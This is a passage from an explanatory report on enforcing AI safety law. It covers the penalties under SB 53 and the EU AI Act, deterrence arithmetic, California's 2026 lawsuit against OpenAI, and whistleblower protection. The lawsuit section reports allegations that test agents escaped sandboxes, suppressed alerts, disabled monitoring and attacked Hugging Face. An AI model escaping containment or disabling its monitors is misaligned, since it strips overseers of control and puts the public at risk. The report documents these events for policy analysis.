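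Legislators weakened these provisions before passing the bill. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

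An early complaint under SB 53 shows how hard it may be to prove a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a misreading of the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Because SB 53 penalises developers for not following their own frameworks, a vague framework is safer for a developer than a precise one.

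The European Union allows much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information, or breaches other duties, such as notification. The Commission can therefore penalise a provider for a carelessly wrong compute figure without showing that the figure misled anyone about danger.

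### Does the fine outweigh the gain?

Economists often model deterrence by comparing what a company gains from an offence with what it can expect to pay:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer saves $20 million by understating its compute to avoid extra tests and a delayed release. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million, which would deter it if the chance of detection were above 20/300, or about 7%.

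| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed to deter a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Never deters |
| SB 53 before the amendments, one violation | $10 million | Never deters |
| Vetoed California bill, later violation, $100 million of compute | $30 million | 67% |
| EU, turnover of $600 million | $18 million | Never deters |
| EU, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 7% |

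Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the Commission fined the larger company $30 million, a tenth of the maximum, the required chance of detection would rise to 67%. Delay also weakens the penalty. For a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $300 million fine five years from now is worth about $186 million today, and the required chance of detection rises to almost 11%.

A court can change the calculation by making the developer give up its gain, a remedy called disgorgement. The developer then stands to lose both the penalty and the gain, so the condition becomes:

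chance of detection × (penalty + gain) > gain

Suppose a developer gains $20 million from a false declaration and, if caught, must give up that gain (disgorgement) and pay a $1 million fine. Deterrence then requires a detection chance of 20/21, or about 95%. Disgorgement therefore makes deterrence possible in principle even with a small fine, but only if almost every false declaration is detected.

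The calculation omits several things that make lying less attractive. Customers may leave, insurers may refuse cover, and the Commission can order a model off the EU market, which could cost far more than the fine. Executives may also fear for their careers. The calculation also omits things that weaken the deterrent. A false figure may be detected but not proved in court, a company close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a fine, and a manager may collect a bonus years before the company pays anything. The calculation does not apply to honest mistakes, which better record-keeping will prevent more reliably than a larger fine.

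It also measures deterrence against the developer's gain, although the harm to others could be much greater. A developer that saves $20 million might expose the public to billions of dollars in damage, and a fine just above the saving would cover only a small fraction of that.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the safety of its testing. The suit followed the July attack on Hugging Face and concerns statements about how OpenAI controls its models, not about how much compute they used.

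The attorney general's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by saying that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

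The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosures that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

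The complaint's title cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The title does not cite SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that the assurances were likely to deceive the public, without proving that OpenAI meant to deceive or that any particular person relied on them. The attorney general can therefore act for people who would struggle to bring their own claims under *Caparo*.

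The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, restitution, disgorgement of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Penalties against the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would exceed $20 million only after more than 4,000 violations. That many violations is plausible because courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

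OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. His response may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than its competitors', but it does not address whether the company's earlier assurances were accurate.

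The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. If the state is right, even investigators with subpoena powers cannot tell whether OpenAI's account is complete.

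No court has ruled on any of this. The most recent report, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, covers a newsletter that Bonta sent on 22 November and mentions no ruling or settlement.

Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits brought its own case under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want to halt further development. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants must show they lost money or property through the unfair practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties.

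### Employees as a source of detection

*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward when it announced the lawsuit. Employees can reveal things that invoices don't show, such as a second training run on another company's chips or a test result the developer chose not to publish.

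Employees can help deter a false declaration even if each is unlikely to report it. Suppose 40 people at Brenner know that its compute figure is false, and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.998^40, or 7.7%. That is just enough for the EU's maximum fine to deter the $20 million offence by a company with $10 billion in turnover. In practice, employees influence one another, and dismissing one could discourage the other 39 from reporting.

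California's SB 53 tries to prevent this by forbidding retaliation against certain employees who report to the authorities or to a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Tech Policy Press criticises the first ground because the act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk so high that an employee could hardly prove one. The second ground avoids this difficulty, because an employee who knows that a large developer misstated its compliance with its framework can report that without having to point to a catastrophic risk.

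The act's own whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Cluster engineers and the accountants who approve cloud invoices are likely to know most about a compute figure, and many of them would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law may still protect them if they report a violation to the authorities. Contractors are in a weaker position because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors as well as employees.

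Large developers in California must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A person who uses it is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, and developers must notify covered employees of their rights every year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An internal report may correct an honest mistake quickly, but it is less useful if the people who receive it approved the false figure.

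An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that relief under SB 53 is limited to court orders and legal fees. A successful claimant might get the job back but no compensation for lost shares or a damaged career. The act also offers no reward for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same percentages of a $1 million fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not persuade a senior engineer to risk shares worth several times as much.
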